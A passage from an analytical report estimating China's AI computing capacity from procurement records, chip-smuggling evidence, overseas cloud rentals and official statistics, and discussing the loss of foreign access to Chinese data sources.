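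Published contract awards show the trend in the PLA's AI purchasing more clearly than the total amount. The PLA published 1,039 AI-related awards from May to December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, an increase of 20%, although McFaul and colleagues report 16%. Some of the increase could come from units publishing more of their purchases.

### What the army asks for

Award notices give few details of what the buyer wanted, so Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, examined more than 9,000 requests from the same two years. They translated the requests with a language model and checked the original Chinese during their analysis. One unit wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Another wanted over 1,000 cameras and 250 drones as part of a security system.

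Many of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, and none was for a major weapons system. Probasco and colleagues infer that many were for trials or prototypes, but they don't know which ones led to working systems. They didn't count requests by military task because some were too vague to classify and others covered several tasks.

Dividing the 2,857 awards by the 9,000 requests doesn't show what share of requests succeeded, because a single purchase can produce a notice of intent, a procurement announcement and an open tender, each of which would count as a request. The PLA may also publish a request but keep the award private.

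These totals also depend on the search terms. Datenna's *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2025) found 1,617 tenders among more than 850,000 military records since 2020 by searching for two Chinese words for "smart" and "intelligence". CSET found over five times as many requests in just two years, probably because it searched for hundreds of terms.

### Requests for American chips

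*The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick, April 2026) reports hundreds of military requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware since 2023. Many other requests in the collection require domestic technology. McFaul and Bresnick say these documents can't establish how widely the PLA uses American chips.

In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen H100s to run models from DeepSeek and Alibaba for research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling. The larger model had 70 billion parameters, which take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. Two H100s have 160 gigabytes of memory between them, so sixteen could run eight copies of the model at once.

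Responding to such findings, an Nvidia spokesman told the New York Times that advanced AI systems usually need at least 100,000 chips, far more than the procurement documents mention, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post Washington export controls*. That is a reasonable point about training a leading model, but an army unit can download a model that somebody else has trained and run it on a few servers, so small purchases can still be useful to the military.

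Some units want to rent computing power instead of buying chips. A July 2024 request was for 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer and required a supplier able to provide Nvidia V100s or A100s. If these were ordinary processor cores, that is about 1,140 cores running all year, or perhaps 10 to 20 servers.

*PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026), from WireScreen, a company that sells corporate data, summarises a study of a larger collection of more than 3,800 military and government records from 2019 to 2025. Over 540 of them name a specific AI chip.

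| Nvidia chip | Records |
|---|---|
| A100 | 177 |
| A800 | 70 |
| H100 | 58 |
| H800 | 17 |

These are counts of documents, so they can't be converted into numbers of chips. Not all of them are evidence of purchases made despite the controls. Some of the A100 records may predate the controls, and the 70 records for the A800 date from the year that chip was legal. But American rules also restrict sales to military buyers and blacklisted institutions, so some of those purchases may still have been illicit. The 58 records for the H100 are the strongest evidence that restricted chips were reaching the market.

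The largest contract in the study was worth 396 million yuan (about $55 million). The National University of Defense Technology, which has been on the US trade blacklist since 2015, awarded it to the distributor Digital China for a cluster of 474 machines. That is about 835,000 yuan per machine, less than half the roughly 2 million yuan that an eight-chip H200 server cost in late 2025. The machines therefore probably contained fewer or older chips, and some may have had none. At the late-2025 price, the whole contract would have bought only about 1,600 H200 chips.

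WireScreen also found a 20-million-yuan contract for the army's logistics force to buy chip-hours from Paratera, a cloud provider. At $2 per chip-hour, the rental price DeepSeek assumed for its training run, the money would pay for about 160 chips running for a year. The chips stay in a commercial data centre, so there is no delivery to an army unit to trace.

Institutions that request chips don't necessarily get them. A Bloomberg article from June 2026, *Nvidia's AI Chips Sought by Chinese Labs*, reported that military-linked universities had sought the newer H200, but it was unclear whether any had got it. Bloomberg found no evidence that the universities had broken US export controls or wanted large numbers of chips. Several blacklisted institutions said on their websites that they were using older Nvidia chips, which is better evidence that they received chips than a tender would be.

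### Fifty-six chips

Universities and civilian institutes also publish notices. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) examined contracts from 1 July 2025 to 15 January 2026 and found that these institutions had bought at least 56 restricted American-designed chips. The chips were worth 11.9 million yuan ($1.7 million), or about $30,000 each.

One buyer was CAICT, the government think tank that produces some of the official capacity statistics. It awarded a contract for four A100s to a company that wasn't an authorised Nvidia distributor. Other institutions included restricted chips in large orders for many products, which makes the chips harder to find.

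The examples also include a tender from Shanghai Maritime University for two A800s and ten RTX 4090 gaming cards to control a container terminal remotely. The university had not yet awarded the contract. If the 56 chips include those twelve, the institutions had bought at most 44.

A few confirmed purchases are enough to show that state institutions can still buy restricted chips through ordinary tenders. Earlier searches also found such purchases. TechNode's *Super Micro, Dell and Gigabyte suspected of illegally exporting advanced Nvidia chips* (2024) describes a Reuters investigation that identified ten buyers, and in August 2024 C4ADS found twelve after searching over 100,000 documents for the New York Times. The purchases have evidently continued for years, though some of the chips may have entered China before the controls took effect.

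To estimate the total from these purchases, an analyst would need to know how many purchases the search missed:

chips found = all restricted chips bought × share bought by public institutions × share in published notices × share named by model

Suppose that public institutions buy 5% of the chips, publish 50% of those purchases and name the model in 20% of the notices. The search would then find 0.5% of the chips, so finding 56 would imply a total of about 11,000. If the three shares were instead 1%, 20% and 10%, finding 56 would imply a total of 280,000. Nobody has measured any of these shares, so both totals are possible.

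C4ADS says its figures almost certainly understate the true volume. The same applies to the 50 export shipments worth $13.4 million that it found in trade data. An analyst shouldn't add the two figures, because that could count a chip twice if it arrived in one of those shipments and later appeared in a university's contract.

### Planned data centres in the western desert

Project approvals can suggest much larger numbers of chips. In July 2025 Bloomberg published an investigation of 39 planned data centres in Xinjiang and Qinghai, in western China, based on investment approvals, tenders and company filings. According to The Decoder, the developers expected to use more than 115,000 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. About 70% of the capacity was planned for one government-backed complex near Yiwu, a county in Xinjiang by the Gobi Desert. An energy company called Nyocor planned to start with 250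 servers, or about 2,000 chips, and lease them to an AI firm.

The approvals are good evidence that developers intended to use restricted chips and told officials so. Bloomberg also confirmed a construction site near Yiwu. But Asia Business Daily's *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers* reports, despite its headline, that Bloomberg found no evidence that anyone had acquired the chips. There was no explanation in the project documents of where the chips would come from. Developers also have a reason to name the fastest chips in an application, because local officials want large totals.

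People familiar with US government investigations told Bloomberg they hadn't heard of the projects. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* reports that they doubted any organised network could supply over 100,000 restricted chips to China, let alone to one region. That objection is weaker now, because the Supermicro scheme alleged in a later indictment may have involved nearly as many chips, though the indictment isn't evidence that any of them went to Xinjiang. Nvidia, which has a commercial interest in playing down smuggling, said smuggled products were unsuitable for building efficient data centres on a large scale, according to RCR Wireless News' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs*.

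Public spending offers a rough check. At $37,500 per chip, including the rest of the server, 115,000 chips would cost about $4.3 billion, or 31 billion yuan. A Reuters review of government procurement documents, published by Malay Mail (2025), found 12.4 billion yuan of state investment in computing centres in roughly the first half of 2025, most of it in Xinjiang. That wouldn't have paid for the chips even if all of it had been spent on them. But private developers could have paid for the rest, and their purchases wouldn't appear in government records.

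Satellite images would provide a better check. If 70% of the chips went to Yiwu, the site would have about 80,000 H100e, almost the same as Huawei's Horinger campus had in August 2026. It would need around 110 megawatts, including cooling, so its cooling equipment should be visible. Epoch AI's database lists no sites in Xinjiang, but this is weak evidence because the database's coverage of China is thin. The developers could also have finished the buildings and filled them with Huawei chips.

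### Secret, vague and cancelled purchases

CSET's studies exclude classified documents, so they probably miss many of the PLA's most important projects. Even published notices sometimes hide the buyer's name. In *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA*, The Wire China takes a hidden name to mean that the buyer is a sensitive state-controlled organisation, and counts the contract alongside those of blacklisted buyers. That inference is probably right in most cases, but readers can't check it for any particular contract.

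Other notices make it hard to tell what was bought. Northwestern Polytechnical University, which has close ties to the military, won almost $700,000 for the "design and verification of a certain model algorithm", a title too vague to identify the work. WireScreen found that military units often asked for Nvidia chips inside servers from approved Chinese brands such as Sugon and Inspur. A notice that gave only the server's brand would look like a domestic purchase, and a search for Nvidia's name would miss it.

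Quantities can also be unclear. In September 2024 Huazhong University of Science and Technology bought 43 "unit months" of H800 time to use over two years. The university rented an average of fewer than two chips at a time if a unit is one chip, or about 14 if it is an eight-chip server.

An American product named in a notice isn't necessarily subject to export controls. In a study of data centres in Xinjiang, C4ADS (2026) describes a vocational school whose surveillance system required American processors and graphics cards, but the cards were too weak to fall under the export controls on AI chips. C4ADS also found that a subsidiary of China Telecom operates at least four data centres in the region and provides services to military or intelligence bodies. Customers that buy computing as a service from such a carrier may never need to name a chip in a public document.

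Many projects are never delivered. The Reuters review found 11 cancelled data-centre projects in 2023 and more than 100 in the following 18 months, about a sixfold rise in the yearly rate. But state investment in such projects rose tenfold between 2023 and 2024, from 2.4 billion yuan to 24.7 billion, so the proportion cancelled may not have risen.

WireScreen treats failed tenders and shortages among suppliers as evidence that export controls make chips harder to get. That is plausible, but Chinese law generally requires at least three bidders, so a tender can also fail because too few companies want a small or low-paying contract.

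Project approvals have probably changed in value as evidence since Bloomberg's investigation. Reuters reported that China's economic planning agency was reviewing the sector and had tightened scrutiny of data-centre projects planned after 20 March 2025. The agency intended to require a customer's agreement to buy computing power and a minimum rate of use. If officials enforce these conditions, a recent approval is better evidence of demand than one from 2024, but the developer still has to obtain the chips.

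## Computing rented abroad and the national total

Official statistics, procurement notices and images of sites in Inner Mongolia all leave out the chips that Chinese companies use in other countries. An engineer in Beijing can log in to a data centre in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, and train a model there much as they would on local machines. US export controls restricted where advanced chips could go, but until November 2026 they did little to restrict who used them remotely. In May the Carnegie Endowment described such rentals as neither clandestine nor illicit. Morrison Foerster notes that when US officials issued the new rule on remote access, they made contestable claims about whether some earlier deals were legal.

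Whether these chips are "Chinese compute" depends on the question. If ByteDance rents a server in Johor from Oracle, the server is American when counted by owner, Malaysian by location and Chinese by user. An estimate of what Chinese developers can train should count chips by user, but an estimate of what they would keep if Washington cut them off should leave out the rented chips.

### Deals, tenders and missing records

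Most of the evidence on rentals comes from press reports of individual contracts. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, according to the Carnegie Endowment. At 2.5 H100 equivalents (H100e) each, the chips amount to 37,500 H100e, almost half of Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's whole Horinger campus in August 2026.

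Reports often give a contract's value but not the number of chips. An analyst then needs two more inputs:

chips = contract value ÷ (price per chip-hour × hours in the contract)

Tencent's deal works out at $80,000 per chip, which would be about $3.04 an hour over three years or $1.83 over five. AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026) summarises a Financial Times report on a British company whose customers include ByteDance and Tencent. At $80,000 per chip, $3 billion would pay for 37,500 B200s, or about 94,000 H100e, but contracts twice as long at the same hourly price would cover only half as many. The summary includes only one chip count, 6,000 GB300s in Indonesia for Tencent. That is about 15,000 H100e, or twice as much if the count refers to Nvidia's GB300 boards, which carry two processors each.

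ByteDance probably rents more computing abroad than anyone else, but its deals are harder to measure. ChinaTalk treats a cluster that ByteDance uses with Oracle in Johor as the biggest variable in its estimate of rented compute. It also cites Wall Street Journal reporting on another ByteDance arrangement, through Aolani Cloud.

Tenders provide more examples of computing rented abroad, but the amounts they record are very small. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese entities use restricted GPUs on Amazon and Microsoft cloud services* describes how Shenzhen University spent about $28,000, through an intermediary, on an Amazon cloud account with access to A100s and H100s. At $2 per chip-hour, that would rent fewer than two chips for a year. The Carnegie Endowment counts at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities that have sought restricted technology through foreign clouds. Such records are good evidence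 that access was easy to get, but they are almost no help in estimating how much computing Chinese customers use.

Governments don't seem to know the total either. In August 2026 a US agency was still mapping how Chinese firms rent Nvidia chips overseas, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (The News International, 1 December 2026) reported that Malaysia's trade minister wanted Washington to share the names of companies importing the chips, because Malaysian officials lacked proper records of the customers.

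### Two estimates of rented compute

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies can use about 1,026,000 H100e abroad, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. The figure comes from a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain input and calculates the total. The inputs include a range for each large cluster that Chinese companies have built or reserved in Southeast Asia. The range is narrow where somebody has confirmed the number of chips, as with the developer INF Tech, and wide for ByteDance's cluster in Johor. ChinaTalk adds ranges for data centres in America, Europe and the rest of Asia, then multiplies the total to allow for undiscovered rentals.

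A month later, King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, gave a range of 670,000 to about 9 million H100e. The two ends answer different questions. King reached the upper one by starting with all the advanced chips sold from 2022 to 2025 and removing those that Chinese companies could not be renting:

| Step | H100e remaining |
|---|---|
| Advanced chips sold worldwide | 20 million |
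| Remove sales to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services | 16 million |
| Remove capacity set aside for American frontier labs | 11 million |
| Remove smaller buyers that don't rent out their chips | 9 million |

The 9 million is everything on the rental market, so Chinese companies could use that much only if no other customer used any. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives some support to one step in the calculation, King's removal of about 5 million H100e for American labs. It puts the combined use of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic at about 4.5 million at the end of 2025. King's figure should be somewhat larger because it includes data centres that opened as late as May 2026.

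The 670,000 figure comes from what journalists and companies have reported Chinese firms to be renting. King thinks the true figure is probably close to it, if the reports are accurate. ChinaTalk's median is about 50% higher, probably mainly because it allows for undiscovered rentals. If both estimates had started from the same reports, a third of all rented compute would have to be undiscovered to explain the difference. That is a modest assumption, given that cloud companies refuse to discuss their Chinese customers. However, press reports often describe chips that a customer has reserved but the provider has not yet installed, which would make both figures too high for the date they describe.

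Electricity provides a rough check on ChinaTalk's median. At the density of SpaceX's Colossus 2 data centre, about 1,175 H100e per megawatt, a million H100e would need roughly 870 megawatts for the computing equipment alone. All of Malaysia's data centres had about 1.3 gigawatts in 2025, and most of them served other customers or used older chips. The median is therefore possible only if much of the computing is outside Malaysia.

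King writes that 670,000 H100e would increase China's compute by over 60%. This implies a starting total of about 1.1 million, which presumably leaves out smuggled chips. King's figure would add 37% to ChinaTalk's total for chips inside China, and ChinaTalk's own figure would add 56%.

### Does distance prevent training?

ChinaTalk argues that Chinese developers probably can't use the rented chips for large-scale training because of latency, the delay in sending data over long distances. If so, the total would greatly overstate the value of the rented million. A reader commented on the article that latency doesn't prevent training, and that Chinese restrictions on sending users' data abroad are probably a bigger barrier.

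Companies can train AI models far from their engineers, but the chips need to be close to each other because thousands of them exchange results many times a second. Light in an optical fibre takes at least 45 milliseconds to travel from Beijing to Johor and back. That delay would severely slow a training run split between the two places, but it makes no difference to a run that stays in one building. Fortune (2025) explained in an article on Johor's data centres that training runs for days or weeks on a fixed dataset, so companies can put it thousands of miles away, wherever land and power are cheap.

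Moving the training data abroad isn't a serious obstacle. DeepSeek pretrained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, which would take up 132 terabytes at four bytes per token. A 10-gigabit-per-second line could carry that in about 30 hours.

Chinese companies' use of chips abroad also contradicts the latency claim. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Alibaba and ByteDance have used Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to train their latest language models. Practitioners told the Asia Society's visitors in mid-2026 that frontier training still relied largely on Nvidia Blackwell-class hardware, which Chinese labs accessed through offshore partners. The practitioners had an interest in how Washington saw their chip shortage, but admitting that they depended on rented computing could only encourage the controls that followed.

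ChinaTalk would be right in the narrower sense that no developer could use all one million H100e for one model, because the rented chips sit in many separate data centres. But nobody in China is training a model large enough to need them all. Tencent's 15,000 B200s in Japan, running at 35% of their 16-bit peak, could repeat V4-Pro's pretraining in about ten days.

Data rules probably limit the kind of work Chinese companies do abroad more than distance does. The companies can pretrain on public web text in Malaysia with little difficulty, but to train a model on Chinese users' conversations, they would have to do the work in China or get the data cleared for export.

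### The supply-side total

ChinaTalk's supply-side total adds compute rented abroad to the compute from the three kinds of chips inside China. The last two columns of the table show how much the total would change if one component were at the low or high end of its interval and the others stayed the same.

| Component | H100e | 90% interval | Effect of low end | Effect of high end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
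| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | −65,000 | +110,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1,345,000 | −258,000 | +893,000 |
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | −344,000 | +196,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | −426,000 | +774,000 |
| Total | 2,842,000 | 1.8–4.8 million | | |

About 1.8 million of the 2.8 million H100e total is inside China. The other million or so belongs largely to foreign companies, so the total overstates how many chips China owns.

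The interval for rented compute is the widest, at 1.2 million H100e, followed by smuggling at 1.15 million. The total could rise most from new evidence of smuggling and fall most from new evidence on rentals. Better figures for legal imports, where the data are already best, would hardly change it. Replacing ChinaTalk's rental estimate with King's 670,000 would reduce the total to about 2.5 million, while using Epoch AI's higher smuggling estimate of 660,000 would raise it to about 3.05 million.

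ChinaTalk's range for the total is wider than the components justify. Adding the four low ends gives 1.75 million and adding the four high ends gives 4.8 million, which almost exactly matches that range. The total would reach either end only if all four estimates were wrong in the same direction. If the errors were unrelated, the usual rule for combining them (the square root of the sum of their squares) would give about 2.2 to 4.0 million. The errors may not be entirely unrelated, but one likely connection would narrow the range further, because a company that can easily rent Blackwells in Johor has less reason to smuggle them to Shanghai.

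Estimates of smuggled and rented compute could also overlap. The 50,000 chips missing from Megaspeed's sites would be smuggled compute if they are now in China, and possibly rented compute if they are still in Southeast Asia. An analyst who added a smuggling figure from an investigation to a rental figure from a list of Malaysian data centres might count them twice.

A single total also hides how different the components are. The 904,000 H100e of Chinese-designed chips consist of about 2.4 million processors, while the rented compute would take only about 410,000 if it were all B200s. Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang has argued that China already has enough compute for frontier AI because developers can make up for weaker chips by using more of them. In *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*, ChinaTalk, which by then put its own total at roughly 2.5 to 2.8 million, replied that an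 aggregate gives only partial information. Adding chips helps, but each one needs power and a link to the others, and developers lose some of the chips' speed to coordination.

The rented figure is also likely to go out of date fastest. Three people cited in AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) said that in early November 2026 Chinese companies were hurrying to rent more capacity abroad before Washington could stop them. The threshold of the rule that followed is about 760 H100e, one fiftieth of Tencent's Japanese deal, so the rule covers nearly every contract large enough to attract press coverage.

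By 2 December Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to Chinese alternatives, according to four people cited in Reuters' *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips after US curbs* (2026). Some rentals will continue, because the rule exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media, as Stan (2026) explained in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. Nobody has published how much of the rented compute ByteDance and others use for these systems, so how far the million will fall is still unknown.

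### Working back from demand

The day after the supply-side count appeared, ChinaTalk published a companion article by Nick Corvino, who estimated how much computing Chinese AI requires and then how many chips that implies. He also arrived at 2.8 million H100e, and the two writers did not compare numbers until they had finished.

For running models, Corvino estimates how many H100e would have to work continuously to handle each kind of use. The largest category is companies that connect their own software to a model. Corvino starts with OpenAI, which disclosed that about 200 organisations had each used more than a trillion tokens in a year, and about 9,000 had used more than 10 billion. Corvino assumes that one H100e processes 800,000 tokens an hour:

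(200 × 10^12 + 9,000 × 10^10) ÷ 8,760 hours ÷ 800,000 ≈ 41,000 H100e

Corvino adds rougher guesses for Microsoft, Google, Anthropic and others, then assumes that Chinese companies use 40% as much computing as American ones, or 50,000 H100e. That implies an American total of 125,000 H100e, two-thirds of which comes from the guesses. Corvino allows another 30,000 H100e for recommendation systems and 45,000 for surveillance, military and industrial uses, which is the least certain figure. The total for all categories is 237,000 H100e.

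Training needs a different calculation because developers do it in bursts. Corvino takes the 2.788 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for V3 and raises the figure by half, suspecting that Chinese labs understate their use. Corvino then allows for several large runs a year at each of five major labs, smaller programmes at ten other developers and five state bodies, and failed experiments. The total is 298 million H100e-hours a year, or about 71 runs the size of the adjusted V3. If training clusters are active for four months a year at 80% use, each chip supplies 2,336 hours, so training takes about 128,000 H100e.

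The whole method then comes down to one line:

(237,000 ÷ 0.55 + 128,000) ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million H100e

The 0.55 is the share of deployed chips that are running models, and the 0.20 is the share of all chips that are in use. The second figure is so uncertain that Corvino's total could be anywhere from 1.9 to 5.6 million. Almost any reasonable supply-side count would have fallen within that range, so the agreement at the midpoint is partly luck.

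The match is also weak because Corvino defines the 20% as a share of every chip China has bought, including those in transit or in reserve. The demand-side estimate should therefore be compared with the 1.8 million H100e inside China, not with a total that includes rented chips, and by that comparison it is over 50% too high.

Corvino's assumed speed of 800,000 tokens an hour is just as doubtful. At that speed, the official volume of 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026 would need 7.3 million H100e running all day, more than anyone thinks China has. Corvino also says that 300 million casual users, at 1,000 tokens a day each, need only about 1,000 H100e, which implies a speed about 16 times as high. At that higher speed, the official volume would need about 470,000 H100e, which is at least possible but still twice Corvino's figure for all uses.

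The method also predicts growth badly. If use of AI models doubled during 2026, the method would put China's stock at about 5 million H100e by the end of the year. If use rose fivefold, which Corvino says is the recent global rate, it would put the stock at 11 million. The official total at the end of September was equivalent to 2.6 million. Operators can evidently serve far more users by using idle chips and making models more efficient, so estimates that assume a fixed utilisation rate soon become wrong. Corvino acknowledges that both ChinaTalk estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out. The demand-side estimate is best treated as a sign that the supply-side total isn't absurd.

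### Comparing the totals inside China

Estimates of the chips inside China differ mostly because they include different things. The estimates below are all for roughly the end of 2025, though ChinaTalk's figures for some smaller chip designers stop in mid-2025.

| Source | What it includes | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, chip ownership | Legal Nvidia and AMD chips, Huawei chips | Just over 1 million |
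| ChinaTalk, same categories | Legal Nvidia and AMD chips, Huawei chips | 1.16 million |
| Official total, converted from 16-bit speeds | AI servers in Chinese data centres | 1.6 million |
| ChinaTalk | All of the above categories of chip, other Chinese designers, smuggled chips | 1.8 million |
| Epoch AI, implied by its smuggling report | Legal, Chinese-designed and smuggled chips | 1.8–2 million |

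Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives the lowest figure, with Chinese companies owning just over 5% of the world's 20 million H100e. ChinaTalk's figure of 2.8 million is almost three times as high, but most of the gap disappears once both figures cover the same chips. Epoch AI's smuggling report describes 660,000 smuggled H100e as roughly a third of China's total, which implies a total close to ChinaTalk's. The two estimates aren't independent, because ChinaTalk took its sales figures for Nvidia and Huawei chips largely from Epoch AI.

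The official total is more useful as a check, since Chinese officials did not build it from American sales estimates. It was 1,590 EFLOPS at the end of 2025, which after conversion is about 11% below ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million and well within the margin of error. Some difference is natural, because a count of sales includes chips that are broken or still in boxes. It is unclear whether Chinese operators report smuggled chips to the government. If they don't, the comparable ChinaTalk figure is about 1.4 million, which is below the official total.

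The totals agree better than their growth rates do. Official capacity rose by about 800,000 H100e in the second half of 2025, although part of the increase may come from a change in who publishes the figure. Half of Huawei's estimated output for the year would be about 225,000 H100e, and half of Epoch AI's estimate of that year's smuggling would add 240,000, which leaves a gap of about 335,000. Chips from smaller Chinese designers and H20s that companies bought before the April ban but installed later could fill some of the gap, but probably not all of it.

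There is no new independent count for 2026. Adding about 710,000 H100e for Huawei's output this year, excluding its delayed 950DT, would bring ChinaTalk's figure to about 2.5 million by the end of December, not counting new imports or chips from smaller designers. That is in line with the official total for September.

Even the highest of these totals is small by American standards. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone was using about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.2 million. That is about as much compute as all of China's companies, universities and government bodies had inside the country.

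## Lost access, secrecy and interested parties

Analysts of Chinese AI depend on documents that people in China can take offline, and since 2022 Chinese authorities and companies have closed several sources to foreign users. Analysts also depend on statements by interested parties. The people who talk most freely about China's chips often sell chips, train competing models or want to change US policy.

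### Databases closed to foreign users

The best-documented loss is of access to China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), an academic portal thought to hold more than 90% of the scholarly work published in China. On 1 April 2023 it cut foreign users off from theses, conference proceedings, statistical yearbooks and the census, according to Times Higher Education's *China block on foreign access to journal portal 'damages knowledge'*. Other parts of the portal stayed open. Two subscribers confirmed the change. CSET's *U.S. Think Tank Reports Prompted Beijing to Put a Lid* quotes a centre's director as saying it had received notice in March, and the National University of Singapore posted a notice, according to a Reuters report in Kitco's *China's top financial data provider restricts offshore access due to new rules* (2023). Before the cut-off, CNKI had already withheld thousands of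 articles from foreigners, according to the political scientist Victor Shih, quoted in South China Morning Post's *A portal to China is closing, at least temporarily*.

Investigators use company registries to trace a chip buyer to its owners. Since April 2023, Qichacha, one of the main registries, has required a Chinese phone number. The China Project's *Cut off from China's data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty* (2023) points out that the requirement makes it hard to check US government reports that relied on Qichacha. Users told Reuters and Bloomberg that its competitor Tianyancha had also stopped working abroad. The evidence is firmest for a third registry, Baidu's Aiqicha, whose website carries a notice refusing access from outside mainland China. Brussee's *Conceptualizing the reverse great firewall* (2026) documents the notice with an archived copy from November 2025.

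Reports conflict on how much access foreign users have lost to Wind, a financial data service. The Wall Street Journal reported that some foreign think tanks and research firms couldn't renew their subscriptions. But more than ten overseas users told BNN Bloomberg (2023) that they had lost only the company-registry data and had renewed without trouble. A Hong Kong user quoted in a Reuters report carried by ThePrint said a Wind salesperson had blamed the law on cross-border data transfers. *The Increasing Challenge of Obtaining Information from Xi's China* (Brussee and von Carnap, 2024) lists Wind as having cut foreign access to its data from 2022, which seems too sweeping.

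The Journal also named patents and procurement documents among the restricted material, according to a summary by investingLive. Any restriction on procurement documents was incomplete. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) draws on contracts dated as late as 15 January 2026, and Probasco and colleagues collected more than 9,000 military requests from 2023 and 2024. This doesn't prove that the sites work normally from abroad, because a researcher with one Chinese internet connection could have collected the notices.

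The reason for the restrictions is less certain than the restrictions themselves. According to the Journal, as summarised by Schneider and Zhang (2023), American think-tank reports on subjects such as the Chinese army's chip purchases had alarmed senior officials. CSET confirmed that it had lost access but could not confirm Beijing's motive. In 2022 the State Council had told officials to prevent leaks of state secrets through "data aggregation", which fits the Journal's account, but Brussee describes the evidence on motive as circumstantial.

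### Websites and documents that disappear

In November 2025 Brussee tried to open all 13,508 Chinese government websites from Shanghai and from 13 places outside mainland China. About 91% loaded in Shanghai, 66% in Hong Kong and 65% in Taiwan, but fewer than half loaded in each of the other places.

Most of the failures were probably unintentional. Roughly 39% of the sites timed out when Brussee tried them from the United States, mostly in inland cities with poor connections. Few were in Xinjiang or Tibet, where censors would have had more reason to act. Only 8.3% of the sites, or 1,125, explicitly blocked American visitors.

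A time-out can hide a block, so Brussee raises the estimate to about 1,420 sites, or 10.5%, apparently by assuming that 5.6% of the sites that timed out also refuse foreigners. But 5.6% is the share among all the sites tested. Among the sites that a request could reach, nearly 10% refused it, and applying that rate to the time-outs gives about 1,600 sites, or 12%.

Anhui province has consistently blocked foreign visitors from its websites since October 2022, and the Supreme People's Court has blocked them from its Chinese-language site since September 2023. Parts of the Inner Mongolian and Xinjiang governments, which oversee regions with large data-centre plans, also block foreign visitors. China's legislature blocked them for only three days in May 2024, and Jiangxi province had lifted its block on provincial sites by the time of the test.

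*China's 'Reverse Firewall'* (Li, 2026) reported in June that several government sites had recently become unreachable from many places abroad. That may be a new restriction, but Brussee's figures show that ordinary time-outs are several times more common than deliberate blocks. An analyst who can't reach a site therefore needs to try it from inside China before calling it blocked.

Some documents never appear online. Chinese policy documents carry serial numbers, so Brussee and von Carnap could use gaps in the numbering to estimate how many were missing. They estimated that the State Council published 88% of its documents in 2015 and 68% in 2022. The science ministry had not released its five-year plan for 2021–25 when they wrote, and after 2019 it stopped publishing the value of its grants for major projects. They also found that 22% of links to official documents from 2021 no longer worked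 two years later. Only 2% clearly came from the document being removed, while most of the rest involved redesigned or inaccessible websites.

Researchers have adapted by using virtual private networks (VPNs) with Chinese addresses and buying files from vendors on the shopping site Taobao, according to The China Project. Brussee notes that China's campaign against unlicensed VPNs has left most established services without servers in the mainland. Brussee and von Carnap warn that workarounds also carry legal risk, because China's amended Anti-Espionage Law appears to target people who use them. Saving a copy of every useful page is safer, but it can't recover what officials never published. Satellite images, American company accounts and other countries' customs records don't depend on access to Chinese websites.

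### Why firms hide and exaggerate at the same time

A Chinese company with restricted chips has reason to hide them from American officials, who could cut off its suppliers. It may also want to hide them from the Chinese government, which is pressing companies to buy domestic chips. Brokers can't be as secretive, because they need to find customers. Chipmakers benefit from appearing able to fill large orders. Local officials have an interest in reporting large capacity totals, and Brussee and von Carnap say that officials occasionally massage statistics.

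These motives can distort both the reported capacity of a data centre and the reported origin of its chips. Suppose a company installs 1,000 smuggled H100s, with a combined 16-bit speed of 990 PFLOPS, and describes them as Chinese chips. The city government then announces 1,980 PFLOPS, which includes a second phase that hasn't been built. An analyst who believes both statements will record twice the real capacity and no smuggled chips.

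Developers can also disclose information selectively. DeepSeek publicised V4's support for Huawei's chips but published less than before about the hardware it used for training.

### Nvidia's denials and Huang's testimony

Nvidia is paid for a chip whether or not the customer later diverts it, and evidence of diversion makes tighter controls more likely. Nvidia and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, long maintained that its most advanced chips were not reaching China illegally. But on 3 December 2026, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as his first public acknowledgement of smuggling.

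The prepared text, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), was more guarded. Huang wrote that no company could stop smuggling alone, and that he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them. He had not believed that Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company at the centre of one of the largest alleged cases, was diverting chips. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang said "It was not a lie" when Senator Elizabeth Warren challenged him over Nvidia's earlier statements that it had found no evidence of diversion.

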